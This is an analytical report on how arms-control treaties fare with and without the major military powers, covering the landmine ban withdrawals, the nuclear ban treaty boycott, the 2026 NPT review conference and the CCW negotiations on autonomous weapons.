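The political scientist Adam Bower gave the fullest defence of treaties made without the great powers in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which studies the mine ban and the International Criminal Court. Bower argues that a treaty can change what the world regards as acceptable even when the strongest states oppose it. In his account, the treaty turns a loose moral complaint into a precise rule, which draws authority from older law that those states accept, above all the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Their officials and officers constantly encounter the rule in alliances, in joint operations and at the United Nations. Some adjust their conduct, while others break the rule but feel obliged to justify themselves, which Bower would count as evidence that it has some influence on them.

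American behaviour fits this account, because a government that felt no stigma would be unlikely to give assurances about its mines. Successive presidents described American mines as safer than other countries', and Biden's officials said that Ukraine would get only types that become inert within weeks and had promised not to lay them in populated areas.

The most damaging reply is a general argument about treaties, made by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in 1996, that high compliance may only mean that states sign agreements that require little of them. On this view, countries without a dangerous neighbour gave up mines they did not expect to need, while countries that expected to need them stayed out. The same doubt applies to the restraint of the countries that stayed out, since the United States gave up exports that earned it little and mines that did not suit the wars it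 was fighting.

The Red Cross, which supports the ban, has long argued that antipersonnel mines have doubtful military value, because soldiers can breach a minefield fairly quickly and are often harmed by their own side's mines. If that is right, giving up mines was sensible but required little military sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that a similar treaty could restrain a weapon that armies regard as decisive. This matters for the nuclear ban, whose supporters took the landmine and cluster munition treaties as their model.

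It is hard to tell whether a ban restrains states until one of them badly wants to use the weapon, as happened when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian forces have laid mines extensively, and Ukraine, a party to the treaty, has used them as well, according to the Monitor. Bower's claim still holds in a limited form, since the trade in mines has stayed small and the great majority of members have remained committed to the treaty, but it is much weaker as a claim about what powerful states do in a large war.

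### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its withdrawal from the cluster munition convention took effect on 6 March 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings*, 2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the security situation in their region. Lebanon joined the mine ban in May 2026, bringing it to its present 162 members.

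Finland, one of the departing states, destroyed about a million antipersonnel mines after joining the landmine ban in 2012 and now plans to buy roughly as many again. Overton (2026) warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that this would put civilians at risk. The headline of Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) presents the return to antipersonnel mines as a European plan.

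Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war may give notice but its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. The United States had tried to change this rule in 1997. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the conditions under which it joined. The Monitor's researchers call the suspension unlawful, because members promise never to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and a ban on a weapon of war would mean little if war suspended it. The legal case against Ukraine looks strong, but it is much less clear what the other members can do, since the treaty has no court and few governments want to punish a country under invasion.

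Russia plainly played a part in the withdrawals, but its absence cannot by itself explain their timing, because Russia was also absent when the five countries joined between 2003 and 2012. The obvious change was its invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Russian membership might not have helped much either. Russia has been a party to the CCW's amended mines protocol since 2005 and has still mined large parts of Ukraine, though the protocol permits a good deal of mine-laying. The five governments want mines to slow an attack across a long border, and they would have that motive even if Russia had destroyed all of its own mines.

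Russia's absence probably affected the politics of withdrawal. A minister in Helsinki or Vilnius can tell voters that the ban restricts only their own side, and the treaty has no clause that releases members when an enemy uses the weapon. But the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable, since Norway also shares a land border with Russia and has remained in both treaties.

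## What did the nuclear-armed states' boycott do to the nuclear ban treaty?

The boycott let other governments agree on a total ban on nuclear weapons after about four weeks of talks, but it also meant that the ban covers no warheads. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The NPT recognises only the first five as nuclear-weapon states, and its Article VI commits every party to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

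### From Oslo to a vote in New York

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces the ban to the 2010 NPT review conference, whose consensus document expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accepted that wording. Norway then invited governments to a meeting in Oslo in March 2013 to hear doctors, scientists and relief agencies describe those consequences. The five powers consulted one another and jointly declined, arguing that the meeting would distract from practical, step-by-step reductions. India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, attended.

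Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, again without the five, and its chairman called the meeting a point of no return. The United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna that December, though Washington had announced beforehand that it would not take part in negotiations there or in preparations for them. Attending carried little risk because the meeting had no text to vote on, but it also gave the two countries no control over what followed. Austria issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. It acted in its own name and so needed nobody's consent, and more than 100 governments later endorsed the pledge.

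| Step | Attendance or vote | What the nuclear-armed states did |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 states | The five declined; India and Pakistan came |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 states | The five stayed away; India and Pakistan came |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 states | The United States, Britain, India and Pakistan came |
| Geneva working group, 2016 | Report adopted 68–22, with 13 abstentions | None came |
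| First Committee, October 2016 | 123–38, with 16 abstentions | Five voted against; China, India and Pakistan abstained; North Korea voted in favour |
| General Assembly resolution 71/258, December 2016 | 113–35, with 13 abstentions | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel again voted against |
| Adoption of the treaty, July 2017 | 122–1, with 1 abstention | None came |

The General Assembly had opened the Geneva working group to every member and allowed it to decide by vote. Many American allies attended and argued for gradual measures. Delegates were close to a compromise report when Australia demanded a vote on the last day. The allies lost, and the report recommended that the Assembly convene a treaty conference in 2017.

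Talks on the treaty opened in New York on 27 March 2017. Outside the hall, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, joined by British, French and other allied diplomats, told reporters that almost 40 countries were staying away. China had announced a few days earlier that it would not take part. Japan's envoy told the conference why Japan could not join the negotiations and did not return.

The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. As the number of ratifications approached fifty, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought the treaty had no effect.

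### The boycotters' reasons and the replies

Haley asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would accept a ban. Britain's ambassador said the talks would not lead to effective progress on disarmament. On the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that the ban ignored the security conditions that make deterrence necessary, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years.

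The organisers disputed whether deterrence provides that security. At the members' first meeting, in 2022, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called the idea "a fundamental error", according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. He reasoned that deterrence works only if a state is ready to use its weapons, which puts everyone at risk if it fails. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows how far nuclear weapons explain the absence of a world war since 1945, and eighty or so years is too short a record to give a reliable estimate of a small annual risk of catastrophe.

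Haley was right about North Korea. It had voted in committee to open the talks but then stayed away from them, so its vote meant little. Her objection was weaker than she implied, though, because the organisers did not expect North Korea to sign. They wanted to stigmatise the weapons first and bring in the states that had them later, as campaigners had tried to do with landmines.

The boycotters' better argument was that a ban puts most pressure on governments that have to answer to campaigners, courts and newspapers, so it might weaken Western deterrence while leaving Russia's and China's alone. This has some support, because the public debate over the treaty has taken place mainly in democracies such as Norway, Belgium, Germany and Japan. The treaty's supporters reply that it also bans nuclear threats, which Russia has made repeatedly since 2022. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned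 "any and all nuclear threats" but did not name Russia.

The five powers also warned that a ban would damage the NPT. The NPT's review conferences have failed three times in a row, but never because of the ban. In 2015, two years before the ban existed, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The 2026 conference broke down mainly over Iran.

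### A fast text and a categorical one

The negotiators met for one week in March and just over three weeks in June and July, and produced a treaty of twenty short articles. The Conference on Disarmament, with the United States and the Soviet Union taking part, worked for twelve years on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992, which has long annexes on inspection and its own inspectorate.

Article 1 bans members from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to transfer the weapons, let another state station them on their territory, or help, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty bans. These provisions would outlaw the policies of all nine nuclear-armed states and the hosting of American bombs in Europe. It is hard to imagine the United States or Russia agreeing to such a text, and either could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

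The delegations that took part still bargained hard over some provisions. They argued over whether to ban threats explicitly, since the UN Charter already forbids threats of force, and those who wanted the ban got it. Some also wanted to forbid the transit of nuclear weapons through members' waters and airspace. Opponents thought no government could enforce such a rule, and the conference left it out.

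The absence of US allies probably affected the wording of Article 1 more than the absence of the United States itself. In the cluster munition talks, NATO members had won the clause on joint operations without the United States taking part. In 2017, all of them except the Netherlands stayed away from the nuclear ban talks, and the treaty has no such clause. By campaigning to keep its allies out, the United States lost the delegations most likely to soften the text on its behalf.

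### A thin plan for taking arsenals apart

The boycott is most visible in Article 4, which gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to disarm. The state can destroy its weapons first, as South Africa did before it joined the NPT in 1991, then join and let an international authority verify what it has done. Or it can join with its weapons, take them off operational status at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. It negotiates the plan with the authority, and the treaty's members approve it.

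The treaty requires its members to designate an authority to verify disarmament, and it left their first meeting to set deadlines for removing weapons that belong to another state (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) and for destroying a member's own. In 2022 the members chose 90 days for removal and ten years for destruction, with a possible extension of up to five years. They based the ten-year limit on outside experts' estimates of how quickly states could dismantle warheads, since no delegation had its own arsenal to plan for.

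Article 4 also does not address the problems that take up most of the time in arms control talks. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. Rivals usually want to reduce their arsenals in step, so that neither is briefly vulnerable to the other, but Article 4 obliges a member to disarm whether or not its enemies do. The New START agreement between the United States and Russia, which only limited long-range weapons, had detailed counting rules and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

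Defenders of the treaty can argue that only a government that is about to disarm can settle these details. South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then reconstructed the programme from its records and material, without a procedure written in advance. That argument is reasonable for a small arsenal but less convincing for Russia or the United States, each with more than 5,000 warheads. Even if the nuclear powers' absence explains why the text lacks detail, their presence might not have produced a more detailed one. The NPT has bound them to negotiate on disarmament since 1970 (France and China since 1992), but this obligation has not produced a plan for eliminating their arsenals.

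### The dispute over safeguards

Critics often cite Article 3, which covers states without nuclear weapons, as the treaty's worst flaw. The NPT already requires these states to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which they declare their nuclear material and inspectors check that none goes missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

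The ban treaty does not make the Additional Protocol compulsory. A member must keep whatever safeguards it had when the treaty took effect for it, and a member with none must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss delegations wanted a higher standard. Critics say the conference could have written new law but settled for a standard from the 1970s. They also find it odd that a state that gives up nuclear weapons under Article 4 must accept checks for undeclared material, while one that never had them may not have to.

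Supporters reply that the NPT does not require the Additional Protocol either. The ban is slightly stricter than the NPT, because a country that already applies the protocol may not drop it. Their reading of the two treaties is the stronger one, but it does not answer the complaint about a missed opportunity.

The ban treaty does not require all its members to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which expands inspections, but the nuclear powers' absence probably had little to do with that. Brazil, one of the sponsors of the talks, has long refused the protocol because it says the nuclear powers should disarm before others accept more inspections. Making the protocol compulsory could have driven away one of the treaty's most important backers. The United States has pressed for the protocol at NPT review conferences for years without making it compulsory there.

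### The one NATO member in the room

The Dutch government attended the negotiations because a majority in the lower house of parliament asked it to in 2016. Campaigners had collected more than 40,000 signatures, enough to force a debate. In the First Committee vote that October, the Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain, while the others voted against.

The Dutch delegation argued in New York, without success, for stronger verification and for a text compatible with NATO membership. In July it asked for a recorded vote and cast the only vote against, saying that the treaty conflicted with its alliance obligations, had inadequate verification and would weaken the NPT. The conference needed only a two-thirds majority, so one sceptical delegation could not change the text. A dozen might have done so, but they might also have prevented a treaty.

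Some states voted for the treaty but did not join it. Iran and Saudi Arabia never signed. Sweden's government decided not to sign in 2019, after an official inquiry warned about the consequences for defence cooperation, and the country joined NATO in 2024. A few of the ban treaty's members do have ties to a nuclear power. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear devices, belongs to a Russian-led alliance.

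### Allies who came to watch and then stopped

States that have not joined the treaty can still attend its meetings. Article 8 invites them as observers, who may speak and submit papers but not vote (Teige 2026, *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*). Four NATO members (Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands) attended the first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, as did Finland and Sweden, which had just applied to join the alliance. The Netherlands did not attend the second meeting, in New York in late 2023.

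The treaty's 2023 meeting drew 94 countries, including some whose defence policies rely on nuclear weapons, according to *Parties to Nuclear Ban Treaty Agree Nuclear Deterrence is the Problem*, published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that campaigned for the treaty. By the third meeting, in March 2025, Germany, Norway and Belgium had all stopped attending. Arms Control Today counted 55 members and 31 observer states at that meeting, eight fewer than in 2023. Norway and Belgium were absent again when the review conference opened in November 2026.

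Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, also held the post in 2013, when he opened the Oslo conference. In October 2026 he told parliament that it was useful to be present where governments discuss disarmament. Teige reports that he said he had sent no observers in 2025 because of heightened threats and the need for NATO unity. Five days before the review conference, he said the government had still not decided whether to send observers.

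Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, called the treaty a "declaratory exercise" and said that attending its meeting as an observer would send a "confusing political signal" about Belgian loyalty to NATO's deterrence. Simon Kenens, a campaigner with the Catholic peace group Pax Christi, quotes both remarks in MO*'s *‘België ontvlucht het debat over het verbod op kernwapens’*. He replies that when Belgium sent observers in 2022 and 2023, Russia had already invaded Ukraine and American bombs were already at the Belgian air base of Kleine Brogel, yet nobody thought Belgium was leaving NATO. He attributes Belgium's absence to a change of government in Brussels.

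That explains Belgium better than it explains Norway, where the same party held the foreign ministry throughout. European governments may also have become less sure of American protection after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and so less willing to do anything that looked disloyal. The timing fits, although none of these governments has given that reason.

Prévot's second objection is partly circular, because the treaty is declaratory only to the extent that nuclear powers and their allies refuse to join it. Kenens overstates the opposite case when he writes that no disarmament treaty began with the consent of the weapons' owners. He includes chemical and biological weapons among his examples, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated both of those bans. His claim is right for landmines and cluster munitions, and the owners of those weapons have mostly not joined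 the bans.

### The first review conference

The review conference drew more countries than any earlier meeting of the treaty, according to a message from ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, reprinted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), published on a personal website, puts the number of observer states at 46, which would be about 50% more than in March 2025. About 1,000 people from non-governmental organisations registered. Australia planned to send the deputy speaker of its lower house as an observer, according to a headline by the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*.

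The treaty's members adopted nine decisions and a consensus declaration, in which they offered dialogue to states outside the treaty and expressed alarm at those states' growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and the modernisation of their arsenals. According to Perera, the members made their scientific advisory group permanent and chose Indonesia to chair the next meeting, in late 2028. They also adopted a plan to add to the treaty's 75 parties and 26 signatories.

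The most practical result was a voluntary mechanism for helping people harmed by nuclear use and testing. Perera describes a database, run by the UN's disarmament office, that would match countries needing assistance with those offering it. The members did not agree on a trust fund to pay for it. UNODA's *Treaty overview* lists work towards the fund among the decisions of the March 2025 meeting, but in 2026 the members put the fund off again. Teige writes that a report prepared for the conference had proposed voluntary contributions and a committee to negotiate operating rules, which a later meeting would adopt.

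The boycott affects the fund much more directly than it affects the declaration. Article 6 requires members to help victims and clean up contaminated land in their own territory. Article 7 requires any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons to assist affected members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China carried out almost all of the world's nuclear tests, but Russia and the other four have not joined the treaty. Kazakhstan and Kiribati must therefore deal with damage that other countries did, and the money must come from governments that never tested a bomb.

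Countries can compensate nuclear test victims without joining the treaty. Perera reports that France's National Assembly passed a reform of its compensation law for test victims on 1 December, during the conference. The treaty deserves little credit for this, because the French law dates from 2010 and people in French Polynesia have campaigned over it for years.

### Warheads, budgets and investors

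The treaty covers none of the world's nuclear warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that their number fell from roughly 14,900 in 2017 to 12,200 in early 2025, but mainly because Russia and the United States were dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal grew from about 270 to 600 over the same period. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states' spending on nuclear weapons rose from about $73 billion in 2019 to just over $100 billion in 2024. According to allAfrica, New START's expiry in February 2026 left the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

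War in Europe and rivalry between the United States and China are much more likely causes of the build-up than the treaty. But outsiders can see no sign in the nine governments' arsenals that the treaty has restrained them.

The treaty's supporters have better evidence in finance. Kenens writes that large banks and pension funds, including some in NATO countries, exclude makers of nuclear weapons based on norms in the treaty. The Dutch civil service pension fund ABP, one of the largest in Europe, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies. In their annual surveys, campaigners counted 306 financial institutions with substantial links to the producers in 2022 and 260 in early 2025.

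The treaty's contribution to divestment is uncertain, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding makers of nuclear weapons more than a decade before the ban existed. Divestment also has not left the companies short of money. The shares and bonds held by the remaining investors rose in value between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same surveys. The companies get most of their revenue from government contracts, so a pension fund that sells its shares has very little effect on what they build.

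The treaty may also have influenced what leaders say. In November 2022 the G20, whose members include six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all such threats five months earlier, and Indonesia, which hosted the G20, had signed the treaty. Russia accepted the wording but went on making threats, so the declaration is evidence of some stigma but hardly of restraint.

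### The conference that the nuclear powers attended

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives some idea of what difference the nuclear powers' presence makes. Diplomats from 130 of the treaty's 191 parties met in New York from late April to 22 May. All five recognised nuclear powers, which hold about 96 percent of the world's warheads, took part.

The five nuclear-weapon states used their seats to shorten the text. Despite their quarrels, they "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft, according to the Arms Control Association. Its *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* adds that they forced out any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue talks urgently. The text shrank from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the last.

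The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the early and last drafts. The early draft had criticised the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a successor to New START, a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and human control over nuclear weapons. Concern about stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries, which the ban treaty forbids, also disappeared. The last draft still mentioned the ban treaty in passing.

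The weakened draft failed too. The United States insisted on a sentence that said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded there was no consensus and never put the text forward. The United States blamed Iran and said it had been ready to accept the draft. Disarmament advocates had already thought the draft weak, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026).

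The nuclear powers' attendance had some value. Other states defeated an American attempt to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement endorsing better monitoring of tests, which they would have had no occasion to make if they had stayed away. If the draft had passed, the five nuclear powers would also have had to discuss reports on their arsenals in person at the next review conference.

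The NPT's failed conferences also leave its parties' legal obligations in place, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards. More than 180 countries have promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. A much smaller group has repeated that promise in the ban treaty. The NPT requires less of the nuclear powers, but its failures put more at risk because it binds five of them, while the ban binds none.

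After the conference, Ireland spoke for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, and complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa had co-sponsored the 2016 resolution that opened the ban talks. These four had attended NPT conferences with the nuclear powers for decades before deciding to negotiate without them.

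## What happens when every military power attends and each can block?

The CCW's parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They have agreed on eleven general principles, a working description of the weapons and a list of possible elements of an agreement. They have not adopted a binding rule, and in November 2026 Russia and the United States stopped them from committing to write one. Iran, which exports attack drones, has never joined the convention. Nearly every other leading maker of such weapons belongs to it and can veto decisions under its consensus rule.

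### From informal meetings to a three-year mandate

The parties began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which took no decisions, so governments had little to object to. In December 2016 the convention's review conference, normally held every five years, set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any party may attend. A session planned for August 2017 was cancelled because several governments had not paid their dues, and the group first met that November.

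By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed. The parties accepted that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Other principles cover legal reviews of new weapons and safeguards against theft or hacking. None obliges a government to give up a weapon or change its design. The last describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject because the treaty is meant to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns. Every party accepted that wording, which gave the military powers an argument against moving the talks elsewhere.

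At the December 2021 review conference, a large group of states wanted to start work on a treaty, but the United States, Russia, India and Israel were among those that refused. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022 and told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

When the group met in March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let it adopt an agenda, arguing that flight bans had kept Russian experts at home. Delegates spent much of the week in informal talks, which leave no official record.

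The experts made more progress in 2023, agreeing that armies must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and naming limits on targets, duration and area as ways of complying. That November the parties gave them a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding beforehand what sort of instrument it would be (UNODA, 2025). It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to a briefing in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties asked for a report by the end of 2026, preferably a year earlier, but the group missed the earlier date.

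### What the experts agreed on

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group under the new mandate. In 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, contains wording on which the experts had provisionally reached consensus, but cautions that no part is final until every part is. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

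Because of the word "and", the description would seem to exclude the many drones in Ukraine that fly the last few hundred metres by themselves towards a target an operator has chosen. China had proposed a much narrower description in 2018, with five features that included a complete absence of human control and no way of stopping the weapon once it had started. A ban on weapons with all five would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build, so China could support a ban in principle while giving up very little.

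The text's main idea is a two-tier approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. The prohibition covers weapons that no army could use lawfully, for example because nobody can predict or control their effects. Commanders using the others would have to exercise enough human judgement and control for the circumstances, and might have to limit the kinds of target, or the area or duration of an attack. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the prohibition adds less than it may seem to. The ICRC has asked for more since 2021, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

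At consultations in early 2026, some participants noticed that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Support for negotiations based on the rolling text still grew from more than 40 states to more than 70 during the week the experts met that March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

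In den Bosch presented a revised report on 3 September, with a day and a half of the final session left. He had deleted one disputed paragraph, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept the verb "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have made existing legal duties look optional. He suggested that negotiators might come back to the paragraph. Austria regretted the loss, since the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Armenia would have liked something on transfers of the weapons, which the draft did not cover.

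Most of the delegations that spoke next were ready to settle. Brazil and Canada called the draft a "landing zone", and South Korea said it could accept the text as it stood. France could live with it, and Australia, Japan and Britain were also broadly favourable. Several of these countries have arms industries advanced enough to build the weapons, yet they did not oppose the two-tier approach. But France stressed that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that this gave everyone more room to compromise, so some of these delegations might have been stricter about binding wording.

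Switzerland warned that any further deletions could bring down the whole package. The next day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two powers' opposition had put agreement in question. The group did adopt a report, but it was heavily watered down, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the report is not neutral. However, the Reuters and Associated Press accounts of the November conference agree with his on the main points.

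### Three proposals for the next mandate

The group's mandate ended in 2026, so the review conference had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed one year of negotiations, with 25 days of meetings and a draft of a binding protocol in 2027.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, allowed two years in his draft of 23 October, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, Løvold reports. That was five more days than the shorter plan provided. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and, before the conference, told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol.

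The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Review conferences are usually five years apart, so this would probably have delayed the next big decision until about 2031. Russia also opposed binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. If that were right, it would be useful to explain how the law applies, which a non-binding text could do. Most of the governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

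The replies partly address different questions. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. It does not specify how much a person must know about a particular target before a machine fires, or how long a machine may search before somebody has to check on it. A protocol could set those rules, but they would restrict the armies that are furthest ahead.

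### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. On Tuesday Pakistan said that the convention's credibility depended on one decision. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the stricter one-year deadline.

By Thursday evening, delegates had put the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording in UN drafts. The debate over content had meanwhile produced a sentence under which a protocol would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon, a new version called for a "framework protocol". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which the parties attach protocols.

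The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as the six o'clock deadline approached. Russia had repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments that day. One diplomat thought positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

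The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a bargaining tactic. A negotiator who cites strict orders from home shifts the burden of compromise to the others, who cannot easily check whether the orders are real. Whatever the explanation, the majority made most of the concessions that night.

| Version | Task for the experts |
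|---|---|
| Peru's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft ready by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that codifies existing law and develops further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions |
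| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd, because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Russia was refusing to let the experts work toward what the convention was created to produce.

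### What the new wording changed

The replacement of "negotiate" may not be the most important change, although it got the most attention. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty if diplomats want one. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee's work led to a treaty in 2024. However, its members knew from the start that they were writing a convention.

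The loss of "protocol" therefore seems more serious. An "instrument" could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. According to Jurist, the experts will recommend whether their text should be binding before the parties decide. A state that dislikes the text can object while the experts draft it, when they make their recommendation, or when the parties meet to adopt it. Under Schialer's version, opponents could still have blocked the protocol at the end, but they could not have argued for two years that writing one was outside the group's mandate.

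The deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions" left the mandate with no stated content. The two-tier approach can still return, because the mandate does not rule it out and the experts have years of drafts to work from. But its supporters will again need the agreement of the governments that had it removed.

The final mandate goes further than the one from 2023 because the experts, who had been formulating elements of an instrument, now have to produce the instrument itself. The majority also kept its two-year timetable, although the United States had proposed five years. These gains are small for three more years of work, and a deadline for an undefined text puts little pressure on states that would be happy with no text.

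### The dispute over observers

On the opening day, Russia raised an objection about the rights of observers, who at CCW meetings include states outside the convention, international bodies such as the ICRC, and campaign groups. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute prevented the conference from adopting its agenda. The dispute also prevented it from adopting its rules of procedure, and the parties did not complete the full review of the convention. Such a review would normally cover the older protocols, including those on mines and incendiary weapons, which do not concern artificial intelligence.

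An agenda is normally a formality, which makes it convenient to block. Under the consensus rule, a single delegation can hold up all of a conference's business without taking a position on any of it. On the Monday, Russia had to defend only its view about who may attend and speak, not autonomous weapons themselves. The other delegations had to choose between conceding the point and losing time from a five-day meeting. They kept talking informally, and much of the drafting took place behind closed doors.

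The objection also matters for who can watch the talks. Campaigners and the ICRC follow the drafting closely, publish what governments say and embarrass those that obstruct. A government that expects criticism has a reason to limit their access, as several did in the cybersecurity talks. But Russia's motive on the first day is uncertain, because blocking the agenda would have helped it restrict observers, use up time or gain something to trade later in the week.

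The similar episode in 2022 suggests that procedural objections work only for a while. The experts lost much of a session but agreed on substance the following year. In 2026 Russia's procedural objection did not stop the conference from adopting a mandate, though it may have made a weak one more likely by leaving so much to settle on the last night.

The convention's routine meetings have suffered too, though for other reasons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the parties' shortened annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, without a general debate, and that delegates spent part of that time setting the dates for 2026. Such a short meeting leaves disagreements for the review conference, where the parties have five days for all their business.

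### What the powers' attendance was worth

The strongest benefit is the shared description of the weapons. Campaigners, lawyers and defence ministries disagreed for years about what an autonomous weapon was, and some governments cited this as a reason to delay rules. The experts now have a text that Russian and American delegates helped to draft. Other states could use it in another forum, and Russia and the United States would find it awkward to dismiss the wording as uninformed.

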